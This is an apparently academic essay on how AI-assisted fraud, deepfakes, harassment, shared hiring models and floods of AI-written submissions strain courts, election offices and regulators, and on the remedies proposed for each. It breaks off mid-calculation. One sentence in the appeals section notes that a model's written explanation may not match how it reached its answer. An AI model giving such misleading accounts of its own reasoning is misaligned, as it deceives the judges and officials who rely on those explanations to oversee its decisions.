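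Nefsky (2023) later gives her own answer in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, arguing that an act can help bring about a result without making the difference. She uses another of Parfit's cases, in which ten thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men. One pint gives each man one extra drop, too little for him to feel. Nefsky thinks adding a pint can still be real progress towards relieving their thirst, and that any good answer must explain why adding it is not pointless.

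An overloaded court is easier to analyse, because one can calculate the effect of a single claim. Suppose again that a court receives 1,100 cases a month and can decide 1,000. Suppose also that every case takes equally long and that the court hears them in order of arrival. One extra claim takes up a thousandth of a month, or about 43 minutes, so each of the 13,200 people who file over the following year waits 43 minutes longer. Nobody would notice that in a wait of several months, but the added delays total about 13 months.

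Courts schedule hearings by the day, so the delay would not fall evenly. At 50 cases a day, one claimant in 50 would wait until the next working day and the other 49 would lose nothing. This resembles Kagan's butcher case, and the total delay is the same as if it were spread evenly. The dispute about imperceptible pain therefore matters little for congested institutions. It matters more for public opinion, where nobody knows whether one flattering chatbot reply brings a society closer to a threshold.

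### Responsibility for accumulated harm

The extra claim delays other people, but the person who filed it may have done nothing wrong. This is a problem for Smuha's definition, which counts only wrongful setbacks as harm. If no claimant acts wrongly, the delay is a societal harm only if someone else is at fault, such as a legislature that refused to pay for more judges.

Kernohan (1995), in *Rights against Polluters*, examines a similar problem with car exhaust. Feinberg called this an accumulative harm, meaning that many people's actions together cause it but no one person's action would be enough. Kernohan argues that the language of rights works well against a single polluter but cannot justify protection from pollution that is both public and accumulative. For example, a woman who falls ill from traffic fumes cannot point to a driver who violated her rights, because no single car made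 her ill.

In a 1998 book, Kernohan extended the comparison to culture. He argued that an oppressive culture spreads false beliefs about who is entitled to what, and that this "cultural pollution" harms people as surely as dirty air does, although they may not notice it. He concluded that a liberal state must take a strong role in reforming such a culture. The idea suits the slow effects of AI on public belief. But unlike clean-air laws, government power over what people believe could easily damage their freedom to form and contest beliefs, which is the social component of collective self-determination.

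Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) argues that people who intentionally take part in a joint project are accountable for what the group does, whether or not their own part made a difference. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* explains that those who took part have a lasting moral connection to the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa does not. They owe a response such as regret and self-scrutiny, even if the same number of people would have died without them.

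This works well for an organisation, because staff who together run a benefits system they know to be faulty share a project, and none of them can escape responsibility by showing that colleagues would have carried on without them. It works less well for users. Nefsky explains in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that Kutz himself recognises "unstructured" harms, which arise without any shared project, as when drivers warm the climate or benefit claimants clog a court. Users could still join a common effort to prevent the harm, but Nefsky doubts that participation alone gives them a reason to, because it is hard to see why a useless contribution counts as doing one's part.

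For policy, it would be better to use Feinberg's broader sense of harm, which does not require wrongdoing. Before it limits exhaust fumes, a government needs to know that the fumes make people ill and that the limit would help at a reasonable cost, but it does not need to find a guilty driver.

### The analogy with environmental law

Smuha looks to EU environmental law because it already protects an interest that everyone shares. Pollution from one city can harm people in another country and people not yet born, even if nobody in the city minds. Like the harms she attributes to AI, pollution can build up slowly from acts that are almost harmless individually. Lawmakers therefore chose not to rely only on injured people to sue. Smuha draws three kinds of remedy from their approach.

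One is an impact assessment. EU law requires an assessment of projects likely to have significant environmental effects before an authority decides on them, and the public can take part. Smuha proposes that a public body do the same before it designs or buys an AI system. It would assess the likely effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, publish the assessment, and invite comments. If the project went ahead, the system would have to meet standards such as those for accuracy and record-keeping, and independent auditors could check it while it was in use.

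Smuha also proposes public monitoring. A new or existing agency would publish independent information on AI's effects on society, as the European Environment Agency does on the state of the environment. This would narrow the knowledge gap and could reveal accumulated effects that no single user of a system can see.

Smuha also proposes rights that anyone can use without proving personal injury. Her model is the Aarhus Convention of 1998, which covers access to environmental information, participation in environmental decisions and access to the courts. Under her proposal, any member of the public could ask an authority about the AI it uses, comment on its plans, and go to court if the authority skipped the assessment or broke the rules. She suggests considering similar rights against private companies whose platforms have become part of public life, with protection for legitimate business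 secrets.

A right to sue without injury addresses the egocentrism problem, because one person's consent would no longer prevent another from objecting. It only partly solves the threshold problem, since lawyers still cost money and most cases would probably come from campaign groups. Access to courts has also fallen short in environmental law, where the UN committee that oversees the Aarhus Convention found in 2017 that the EU did not fully comply with the convention's rules. The public comments that Smuha wants for impact assessments could become as misleading as the AI-written letters in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' example.

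The analogy is weakest on measurement, as Smuha acknowledges. An inspector can test a river sample against a legal limit, but there is no such test for the rule of law. Smuha suggests dividing it into parts that people can assess, as the World Justice Project does in its Rule of Law Index. Such an index can show that the rule of law in a country is weakening, but it cannot easily show that a particular AI system caused the decline, because corruption or a hostile government could lower the same score. Narrower measures would be more useful for regulation. For example, an agency could compare offices that use an AI system with offices that don't, looking at how long people wait for a hearing or how often courts overturn the offices' decisions.

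Pollution also differs from many of the acts that overload institutions because nobody wants exhaust fumes for their own sake. A regulator can try to reduce fumes as far as cost allows, but it cannot simply aim for fewer valid claims and appeals, which are worth having. Better measurement would not remove this difference.

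## How fraud, harassment and discrimination can damage institutions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that fraud, harassment and discrimination become sociopolitical risks when they grow or combine in ways that degrade institutions, as when persuasive messages accumulate until they sway an election. Harm to individual victims must in turn damage an institution such as a court, an election office or a parliament. There is evidence that this happens, but AI's role is often small or unknown.

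### Fraud and the value of proof

A person who falls for a fraud loses money, and the usual remedy is to recover it and prosecute the thief. Recovery depends most on acting quickly. In 2025 an FBI team tried to stop 3,900 fraudulent transfers worth $1.16 billion and froze 58% of the money, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). When a city office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account, its bank could recall the payment because the team had already acted against that account for another victim.

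Fraud can teach people to distrust genuine calls, and recovering the stolen money does not restore their trust. Suppose a tax office phones 1,000 people a week about their returns, and impostors phone ten. Someone who gets such a call can be 99% sure that it is genuine. If voice cloning lets the impostors make 1,000 calls a week, only half the calls are genuine, and it becomes sensible to hang up. The tax office must then send letters or ask people to ring back on a published number, which is slower, and some people will miss a deadline. This is a societal harm in Smuha's sense, because it affects people whom no criminal called. The same applies to any recording or document that courts, banks or newspapers used to accept because it was hard to fake.

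The FBI's figures fit this account but don't establish it. Complaints about criminals posing as government officials rose from 17,367 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025, and losses almost doubled to $798 million. Yet only 260 of the 2025 complaints, less than 1%, mentioned AI. Across all types of crime, AI-related losses were $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion total that SecureWorld (2026) reports.

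The true share is probably higher, since many victims cannot tell that a voice or a message came from a machine. The Consumer Federation of America estimated that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times the FBI's figure, and the federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's total. The higher number therefore probably reflects a general allowance for unreported crime and is weak evidence about AI in particular. Measuring the damage to institutions would require counting the genuine calls that people ignored.

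### The New Hampshire robocall

A robocall in a synthetic version of Joe Biden's voice is one of the best-documented cases of political impersonation with AI. The caller ID falsely showed a local Democratic official's number, which made the message more believable. One estimate of 25,000 recipients is uncertain, and the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) refers only to thousands. The state's attorney general announced an investigation on 22 January 2024, the day before the primary.

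Steve Kramer, a political operative, admitted that he was behind the calls. He was accused of hiring a magician to make the recording, and the FCC, the US communications regulator, fined him $6 million, according to NHPR's *Alleged coordinator of faked Biden robocall slapped with $6M fine* (2024). Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, according to WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters* (2024). Prosecutors also charged Kramer with voter suppression, a felony, and with impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on every count in June 2025, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

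Nobody seems to have measured the effect on turnout. Kramer told an interviewer that he had not suppressed it, and noted that Biden easily won the primary as a write-in candidate (Fortune, 2024). But Biden could have won easily and still lost votes. If one recipient in a hundred stayed home, 250 people missed the primary, too few to show up in the turnout figures.

The robocall is better evidence of how much work it takes to respond to a fake. One cheap recording led to a forensic investigation across several states, two regulatory penalties and a trial. But existing institutions could find the source and punish those involved, at least when the calls were few enough to trace. Existing law also covered much of the conduct. Georgetown's Free Speech Project lists three federal telephone and telemarketing laws that the calls may have broken, none of them written for AI.

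### Politicians who dismiss true evidence as fake

Realistic fakes can also help people who have done something wrong. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron suggested that as the public learns how good fakes have become, guilty people will find it easier to dismiss genuine evidence as fake. They called this benefit the liar's dividend, according to the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute.

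Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the idea in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read or watched a real report of an embarrassing or offensive remark by one of four politicians, two from each party and none still in office. In most of the experiments, some participants saw no response from the politician. Others saw an invented response calling the story false, which either stressed how hard it has become to know what is true or blamed the politician's opponents. All participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

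The false statements increased support for the politician when they were made in response to written reports. Support rose by 0.17 standard deviations when he stressed uncertainty and by 0.21 when he blamed opponents, which are small to medium effects by the usual standards of such research. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed him fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the other party became slightly less opposed to him.

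The statements mostly failed against video. Only one of four comparisons showed a gain, in November 2022, for statements in which politicians blamed their opponents. This fits poorly with Chesney and Citron's theory, which was about fake video and audio. But the experiments ended just as ChatGPT appeared, before convincing video generators were widely available. People may now find it easier to believe that a genuine video is fake, so the video experiments need repeating.

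The experiments also leave AI's contribution in doubt, because a plain denial may work about as well, and politicians could issue denials long before deepfakes existed. In an experiment with 2,996 people, politicians who called a story fake gained more support than those who apologised. They also did slightly better than those who simply denied the story, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

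Schiff and colleagues also expected trust in the media to fall when politicians called true reports false. Trust was not lower than when politicians stayed silent, perhaps because it was already low or because each participant saw only one such claim. The experiments therefore support the conclusion that a politician can partly escape accountability by calling a true written report false, but they do not show a general collapse of trust.

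### Harassment of officials, journalists and politicians

Harassment causes fear and distress, and sometimes puts the victim in physical danger. The victim can ask a platform to remove the abuse, go to the police or seek a court order, each of which deals with a particular abuser or message. Harassment can damage an institution when enough people resign, decide not to apply, or stop speaking about certain subjects.

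In May 2024 Cathy Darling Allen retired after nearly 20 years as head of elections in Shasta County, California. She had heart failure, and wrote that she needed less stress to recover, which was hard to achieve while running elections in the current climate. Her successor resigned within a year, also for health reasons. The county then appointed Clint Curtis, who has embraced fringe theories associated with the election-denial movement, according to *Turning the Tide on Turnover*, a study by the US political reform group Issue One.

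Issue One found that half the counties in eleven western states changed their chief election official at least once between November 2020 and November 2025. About 76% of the departures were voluntary. Officials changed in 80% of counties where the 2020 presidential result was close, but in only 40% of those where one candidate won by more than 50 points. This pattern suggests that political pressure drove people out, but it doesn't prove it, because "voluntary" includes ordinary retirement, larger counties also had more turnover, and national turnover has been rising since 2000.

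AI cannot have started this wave of departures. In nearly all of the eleven states, they peaked in the year after the November 2022 elections, when chatbots and image generators had only just reached the public. Issue One attributes the hostility partly to false claims by Donald Trump and his allies about the 2020 election.

More recent surveys also point to older kinds of abuse. In the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026*, 32% of officials reported threats, harassment or abuse because of their job, down from 38% in 2025, so the problem did not grow as AI tools spread. Of those who had been threatened, 65% had been threatened in person, most often at the office. The survey also found that 63% of officials were concerned that AI would make their work more difficult or dangerous, which measures worry rather than incidents. Only about one in ten of the officials invited took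 part, which is a weakness of the survey.

Similarly, the FBI's count of harassment and stalking complaints rose from 11,672 in 2024 to 21,557 in 2025, but only 763 of the 2025 complaints (3.5%) mentioned AI.

AI plays a growing part in the abuse of women in public life. Anyone can now make a sexual image of a journalist from an ordinary photograph. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026) drew on a 2025 survey of women in 119 countries, including journalists, activists and human rights defenders. Close to one in four had experienced abuse involving AI, according to UN Women Australia's *Seven in ten women human rights defenders, activists and journalists*. UN Women reports that nearly half of the women journalists censored themselves on social media because of online violence, and 22% did so in their work.

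This is stronger evidence of institutional harm than a count of abusive messages would be, because the public loses whatever a journalist decides not to publish. But it does not show how much of the silence AI caused. Self-censorship on social media was about twice as common among the journalists as AI-assisted abuse was in the wider group, so much of it must have other causes. Posetti and colleagues describe AI as intensifying existing patterns of harassment, which is a fair reading of the numbers.

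Members of parliament face similar hostility. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, surveyed 519 MPs around the world, and 71% reported violence from the public, defined to include online abuse (IPU, 2026). According to UN News (2026), deepfakes and other AI-generated content amplify the abuse, as do polarisation, economic pressure, social media and declining trust in institutions.

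Abuse of women MPs was already common before generative AI. According to IPU (2025), 85% of women MPs in Europe reported psychological violence in a 2018 survey, as did 80% in Africa in 2021 and 76% in Asia and the Pacific in 2025. These figures do not show a decline, because they come from different regions. They also do not show how many women left politics because of the abuse, which we would need to know to judge the damage to parliaments.

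### Discrimination when employers share a model

If an employer rejects someone because of her race or sex, she can sue, but lawsuits are slow and hard to win. People more often apply elsewhere, which works as long as different employers make different mistakes.

Suppose five employers each reject 20% of applicants, and everyone applies to all five. If the employers decide independently, the share of applicants whom all five reject is

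0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032

or about 0.03%. Out of 100,000 applicants, that is 32 people. If all five employers use the same model in the same way, they reject the same 20,000 people. Each employer's own rejection rate is still 20%, so an inspector who looked only at that rate would notice no change.

Real employers never decide fully independently. Recruiters share prejudices, and some applicants are unsuitable for all five jobs, so all five employers would reject more than 0.03% of applicants even without AI. But if the employers use the same model for only one applicant in ten and judge the rest independently, all five reject about 2% of applicants, more than sixty times the rate if they judged everyone independently.

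Employers can lose from this as well. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed two competing firms that rank the same candidates imperfectly. A shared algorithm may be more accurate than either firm's own recruiters. But if the firms rank candidates separately, one may hire a good candidate the other overlooked, and a shared ranking removes that chance. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that each firm can have good reason to choose the algorithm whatever the other does, even though the two would hire better people overall if neither used it.

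In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues measured shared errors by dividing the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. In the example of the five employers, this ratio is 625. On datasets used in fairness research, training several systems on the same data reliably made their failures overlap more. Building different systems on one general-purpose model did not always increase the overlap, and the results depended on how developers adapted the model. These experiments cannot show how often real employers all reject the same people.

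The institutional harm is that courts and regulators, which usually examine one employer at a time, can miss a pattern of discrimination that exists only across employers. The problem is worse when the state makes the decision, because a citizen cannot, for example, switch to a different tax authority.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare and could demand it back if they turned out not to qualify. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to give applications a risk score, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. The model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The officials could see that an application had a high score, but not why.

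The model was a narrow scoring tool, unlike today's general-purpose AI, and much of the damage came from how officials and courts applied the law. A parent who had missed a signature, or failed to pay a small part of the childcare bill, could have to repay the whole year's allowance. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, upheld this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Some cases began without a risk score, because the authority also investigated parents as a group when it suspected their childcare agency of fraud.

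In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of more than 200 families. Lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament kept asking questions, and in December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its findings as *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"). It concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and held parliament and the courts responsible as well as ministers and officials. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021. At the time, officials believed about 26,000 parents were victims. Later that year the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

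The resignation was a form of accountability, but it came years after the first families asked for help. In the meantime, the courts that should have protected them mostly upheld the demands for repayment.

### Why appeals and audits fail

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this kind of problem unauditable authority. They say it arises when decisions are opaque, there are too many to review one by one, and barriers keep inspectors out. All three conditions were present in the Dutch case.

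People cannot effectively appeal a decision if they don't know the reason for it. A Dutch parent could not argue that her nationality had triggered the review if neither she nor the official knew that it had. A modern language model could supply an explanation, but there is growing evidence that a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer. A court can test an official's account by cross-examining her under oath and comparing it with those of her colleagues, but there is no equally reliable way to test a model's explanation. A fluent explanation could be worse than none, since it might satisfy a judge who would have questioned an unexplained score.

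An AI system can handle millions of decisions where a caseworker handles hundreds, but appeals still deal with one case at a time, so patterns across cases are easy to miss. Each Dutch appeal could look like a dispute over one family's paperwork, and nobody could see the effect of nationality without comparing many files. Audits by sampling can also miss errors that affect many people. If a system makes a million decisions and gets one in a thousand wrong, 1,000 people receive a wrong decision, but an auditor who checks 100 decisions at random has a 90% chance of finding no errors. She must check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

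Secrecy can prevent the comparison. Dutch parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. When a private company supplies the system, trade secrets and contracts can also keep inspectors from examining the model, its training data or its settings, even if the inspectors have the technical tools.

Adding a human check may not help because, as Smuha observes, the official may be unable to judge the system's answer. *From Democracies to Autocracies* calls oversight without real enforcement a symbolic safeguard. It identifies users who don't follow the rules as one reason human oversight fails, in democracies as well as dictatorships.

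Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that human officials can be opaque too. A model is easier to audit in one respect, because an inspector can change an applicant's nationality, run the model again and see whether the score changes, whereas she cannot repeat a decision an official made five years ago. The test requires access to the model as it was when it scored the applicant. Secrecy is the best obstacle to tackle first, because an inspector with full access can run thousands of these tests automatically without understanding the model's inner workings.

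### Four routes from personal to institutional harm

Some damage to institutions grows in proportion to the number of individual harms. Each report of fraud takes up an investigator's time, so twice as many reports need about twice as many investigators. In such cases, that number is a good guide to the burden on the institution, and there is little need for a separate category of risk.

The number of people harmed is a poor guide to institutional damage when an institution needs a minimum capacity to function. An election office with eight trained staff may need six to count votes properly. It can manage after two resign because of abuse but not after a third, even if the third person suffered no worse abuse than the others. The danger therefore depends on how much spare capacity the office has. Floods of lawful claims can similarly exceed a court's capacity.

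Institutions whose errors are correlated can do more damage while making fewer mistakes. If the five employers adopt a better shared model that rejects only 15% of applicants, each employer rejects fewer people than before, but 15% of applicants are now rejected by all five, compared with 0.03% when the employers decided independently. Improving the model further reduces that share only slowly. A second opinion from someone who doesn't use the model could help more, even if that person is less accurate, because they will make different mistakes.

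Trust can fall even without more victims, since people may start to doubt genuine calls after hearing about one convincing fake. This route has the weakest evidence of the four, because Schiff and colleagues found no general loss of trust compared with silence. It is also the hardest to address with warnings because, if Chesney and Citron are right, teaching the public that any recording could be fake also gives liars a better excuse. A published number that people can ring to check a call avoids this problem, because it lets them confirm genuine calls as well as reject false ones.

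## How acceptable submissions can overwhelm public bodies

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a bureaucracy congested by more letters than its officials can read. This can happen without any wrongdoing, whereas fraud, harassment and discrimination damage institutions by harming a victim. The congestion is the clearest case of institutional harm without a harmful output, since a reviewer who checked the letters one by one would approve them all.

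### Effort as a limit on demand

Until recently, an objection to a building project or an appeal against a benefits decision took hours to write. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that this effort kept submissions within the number that officials could read. Schmitz and colleagues distinguish the effort of learning the rules, the effort of complying with them and the emotional toll of dealing with officials. A chatbot reduces all three, because it can explain who qualifies, draft the letter and help with the follow-up. People submit more when it takes less effort. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%.

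The effort of writing a submission was a crude filter that kept out people with good cases who wrote badly and did little to stop anyone with a grievance and plenty of time. After the 2020 presidential election, activists who didn't need AI to do it sent US election offices so many requests for public records that places such as Maricopa County, Arizona, had to move staff from election work to finding documents.

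A court can't refuse a valid claim because it already has too many. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) notes that US federal agencies must take public comments into account when they write regulations.

Suppose an office can read 600 letters a day. If 500 arrive each day, it keeps up. If 1,000 arrive, its backlog grows by 400 a day, and after 20 working days 8,000 letters are waiting, more than 13 days' work. AI need not write most of the letters to cause this, because a backlog forms whenever more than 600 arrive in a day. Longer letters can also cause a backlog. If each takes twice as long to read, the office can read only 300 a day and falls behind even when 500 arrive.

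Each sender may still have good reason to send more. Suppose 1,000 people write each day, and the office reads 600 letters chosen at random and discards the rest. Someone who sends one letter has a 60% chance that an official reads it. If she sends two differently worded letters while everyone else sends one, her chance of having at least one read rises to 84%. But if everyone sends two, it falls to 51%, and if she alone went back to one letter, her chance would drop to 30%. The office now hears from about 510 people a day instead of 600, for the same amount of reading. Game theorists call this a congestion game, in which each person's use of a shared resource makes it worse for the others, as with drivers on a crowded road.

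### Fake comments and AI-written letters

In 2017, before generative AI, the FCC received a record number of public comments when it proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. It received more than 22 million, including one in the name of a man who had died seven years earlier. New York's attorney general later found that about 18 million were fake. A broadband industry group spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per comment, on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that a college student in California apparently submitted another 7.7 million.

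Three marketing firms that supplied fake comments agreed to pay $4.4 million, but New York's attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*.

These submissions were unacceptable because their supposed authors had not written them. They were also easy to spot. Only 6% of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of the total, according to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. A language model can remove that clue by wording every comment differently.

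In the same article, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner describe a field experiment they ran in 2020 to see whether legislators would respond to AI-written letters. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues. Kreps and Kriner trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on these letters and had it write more. They then sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators and compared the reply rates for the two kinds.

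Legislators answered 17.3% of the human letters and 15.4% of the AI-written ones, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. The response rates were almost identical on gun control and health. On education, the rate was slightly higher for the AI letters, though the difference could be due to chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, it was about four percentage points lower for the AI letters.

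A reply shows that an office thought an email worth answering, but not that the email changed a vote. The human letters also came from students who had been asked to write them, and constituents with something at stake might have received more replies. On the other hand, GPT-3 made mistakes that newer models rarely make, such as an email in which "Rebecca Johnson" called herself a single father. Letters from a current model would probably get more replies.

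### Recent comment campaigns

In June 2025 Southern California's air-quality board voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on gas heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, when most proposals attract only a handful of comments. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* attributed the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertised an AI-powered campaign platform. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that the company's chief executive has since denied using AI in this campaign. The regulator contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, three knew nothing about the emails.

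The emails may have influenced the vote, but the board also faced other pressure. The consultant behind the campaign said that almost 40 local governments had opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge. Officials in the Bay Area later recommended delaying similar rules after another campaign, run by a group accused of using AI. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that Chevron had given the group $150,000.

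New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, reviewed all 17,419 comments on an air permit for Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. About 60% were copies of one letter in favour, sent from some 9,000 internet addresses. About 4,700 more, mostly opposed, came from just 17 addresses (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments*). Torrez did not establish who had sent them, and form letters can be copied without AI.

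All three campaigns make it harder for officials to learn what the public thinks. But they are weak evidence that acceptable letters can overwhelm an office, because the clearest wrong in them is impersonation and AI's role is unproven.

### Courts, planning offices and records requests

Courts offer better evidence because they keep a record of every case. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million US federal civil cases filed between 2008 and 2025. The share brought by people without a lawyer was almost flat before the release of ChatGPT, then rose by about three percentage points a year. It averaged 11.33% before the release and 16.94% afterwards. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found a similar rise in a larger set of cases. The increase was concentrated in case types that rely on formulaic documents, which fits the theory that AI is helping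 people write them.

Cohen-Sasson also looked for signs of AI in a sample of 12,842 complaints by people without lawyers, drawn from two categories that included civil rights. After adjusting for false positives in complaints from before ChatGPT, 13.9% of the later complaints written without a standard form appeared to be AI-written. People without lawyers now file about 6,400 cases a quarter, up from about 4,150. This increase makes up more than a third of current cases, so AI-written complaints seem too few to explain all of it. But the test would miss people who asked a chatbot for advice and then wrote their own complaints, and the study cannot show what caused the rise.

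The number of civil cases in the federal courts rose by only 2.9%, because people with lawyers filed slightly fewer, so the courts are not flooded like the office in the example. The extra burden depends on how much more work a case takes when the plaintiff has no lawyer. Complaints that looked AI-written cited more law than the others, but judges dismissed them more often (61.1% against 53.6%). Someone at the court still has to read the citations before a judge can reject the argument.

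Long submissions are a problem elsewhere too. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages, according to Schmitz and colleagues. The Irish office that hears appeals over requests for environmental information stopped accepting those appeals by email in April 2026. Its officials worried that they might miss the point of a very long AI-written appeal, although one noted that the office had not yet received many such appeals, according to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026).

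In the broadest survey, Schmitz and colleagues used a language model to search for affected services in 12 countries. Of 2,288 candidates, 84 met their conditions, which included that an official or another credible source had publicly blamed AI. Officials blamed AI in 58 of these cases. Requests had become longer or more complicated in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. The survey covers only cases that somebody noticed, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Schmitz and colleagues judge the strain so far to be moderate, and found that government responses such as dismissing comments in batches appeared to work.

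Officials can also blame AI for a surge that has other causes. Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rose steeply in 2025, and experts cited payment scams and publicity about the government's attempt to dismantle the bureau as causes, according to American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* (2025).

### The cost of checking claims

Officials have to check claims as well as read them. One resident of the English Midlands sent more than 500 emails, all seemingly AI-generated, objecting to a single housing development. According to Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system*, they included a 160-page report, full of errors and irrelevant material, on the developer's 35-page transport statement. At two minutes a page, reading that report takes more than five hours. Checking whether each policy it cites exists and applies takes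 longer, and the planning officer can't safely skip these checks because one of the objections may be right.

Claims also take less effort to produce than to check, which contributes to what Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call an epistemic flood. To correct a false claim that has spread, someone must find the different versions, trace their source, write a reply and get it to the same audience. Tracing the source alone can take a lot of work, as it did with the New Hampshire robocall. Platforms that cannot check everything rank posts by signals such as engagement and repetition, which a campaign with many accounts can fake.

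Sometimes a quick rebuttal is enough, as it was with the fake surrender video of President Zelenskyy. It helped that the video was crude, that the Ukrainian government knew immediately the claim was false and had only one story to deny, and that much of the world was already listening.

Forgers can now make far more convincing videos, so governments can no longer rely on poor quality to expose fakes, but they can still quickly deny a false announcement made in their name. A planning officer who receives 500 emails has a much harder task, because she has hundreds of claims to check and does not know in advance which are false.

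### Easier access and faster reading

The fall in effort also helps people who previously found it too hard to make a submission. Kreps and Kriner (2023), in *How AI Threatens Democracy*, accept that chatbots could increase civic engagement by helping people navigate a complicated bureaucracy or write to an official. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, complaints that looked AI-written were more likely than the others to come from first-time filers, so a few habitual litigants cannot account for most of them.

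Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* reads Shah and Levy's findings as a hint that AI may be helping people get to court without lawyers. Levy is less sure that this improves access to justice, because, as he told MLex in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, people without lawyers still very rarely win. The gains may also not reach the people who need them most, since the share of plaintiffs without lawyers fell in Social Security and immigration cases, where many people are presumably poor.

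AI can also help officials read submissions. Researchers at the University of Liverpool and planners in the Cambridge area developed a tool that summarises public responses to planning consultations. In its first trial, the tool cut the analysis time from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes, and five more planning authorities reported efficiency gains of around 90%, according to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026). If the office in the example could cut its reading time by 90%, it could handle 6,000 letters a day, so 1,000 would cause no backlog.

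A summary is no use if it leaves out the one resident who knows the site floods. Human readers also miss things and may give more weight to whatever they read last, as University of Liverpool's *The government wants local authorities to embrace AI* (2025) points out. A fair test would therefore compare the AI tool with a tired planner working through 100-page submissions.

Faster reading helps least where a person must still make the decision. A judge with a perfect summary still has to hold a hearing and give reasons. Former US officials also warn that courts may overturn regulations that agencies wrote with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

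### Whom each remedy excludes

Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to cope with most surges, but fear they will do so by making services harder to use, because that is the quickest response. This approach also tends to shut out the people AI has just helped to take part.

Fees discourage people from sending large numbers of letters. The Irish office charges €50 per appeal, so 500 appeals would cost €25,000. But €50 is a serious sum for someone living on benefits, though trivial for a property developer. Charging people who apply for welfare is also illegal in many places. Charging only for repeat submissions would be fairer, but the office would need to know who was writing. Dutch lawmakers took a narrower approach by stopping intermediary firms from collecting fees on certain requests. People can still object to a property valuation themselves, although those who relied on a firm to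 do it may give up.

Identity checks would have stopped many of the fake FCC comments, and they let an office limit how many letters each person sends. But they exclude people who lack the right documents or are afraid to give their names, such as an employee reporting her own company. They also don't stop real people from each sending one polished letter, as happens in the comment process that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues imagine.

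Easier substitutes for checking identity can be badly unfair. In New Mexico, a limit on comments per internet address would have removed most of the 4,700 comments that came from 17 addresses and mainly opposed the data centre. It would have left most of the form letters in favour, because they came from thousands of addresses. The US consumer bureau is considering limits per phone number or internet address, according to National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*. Such limits could block fraud victims who share a computer in a library or a shelter.

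**Automated triage** sorts letters before an official reads them, and the simplest version tries to remove the synthetic ones. Suppose 99,000 synthetic and 1,000 genuine letters arrive, and a filter catches 95% of the synthetic letters but wrongly rejects 2% of the genuine ones:

synthetic letters passed: 99,000 × 0.05 = 4,950

genuine letters passed: 1,000 × 0.98 = 980

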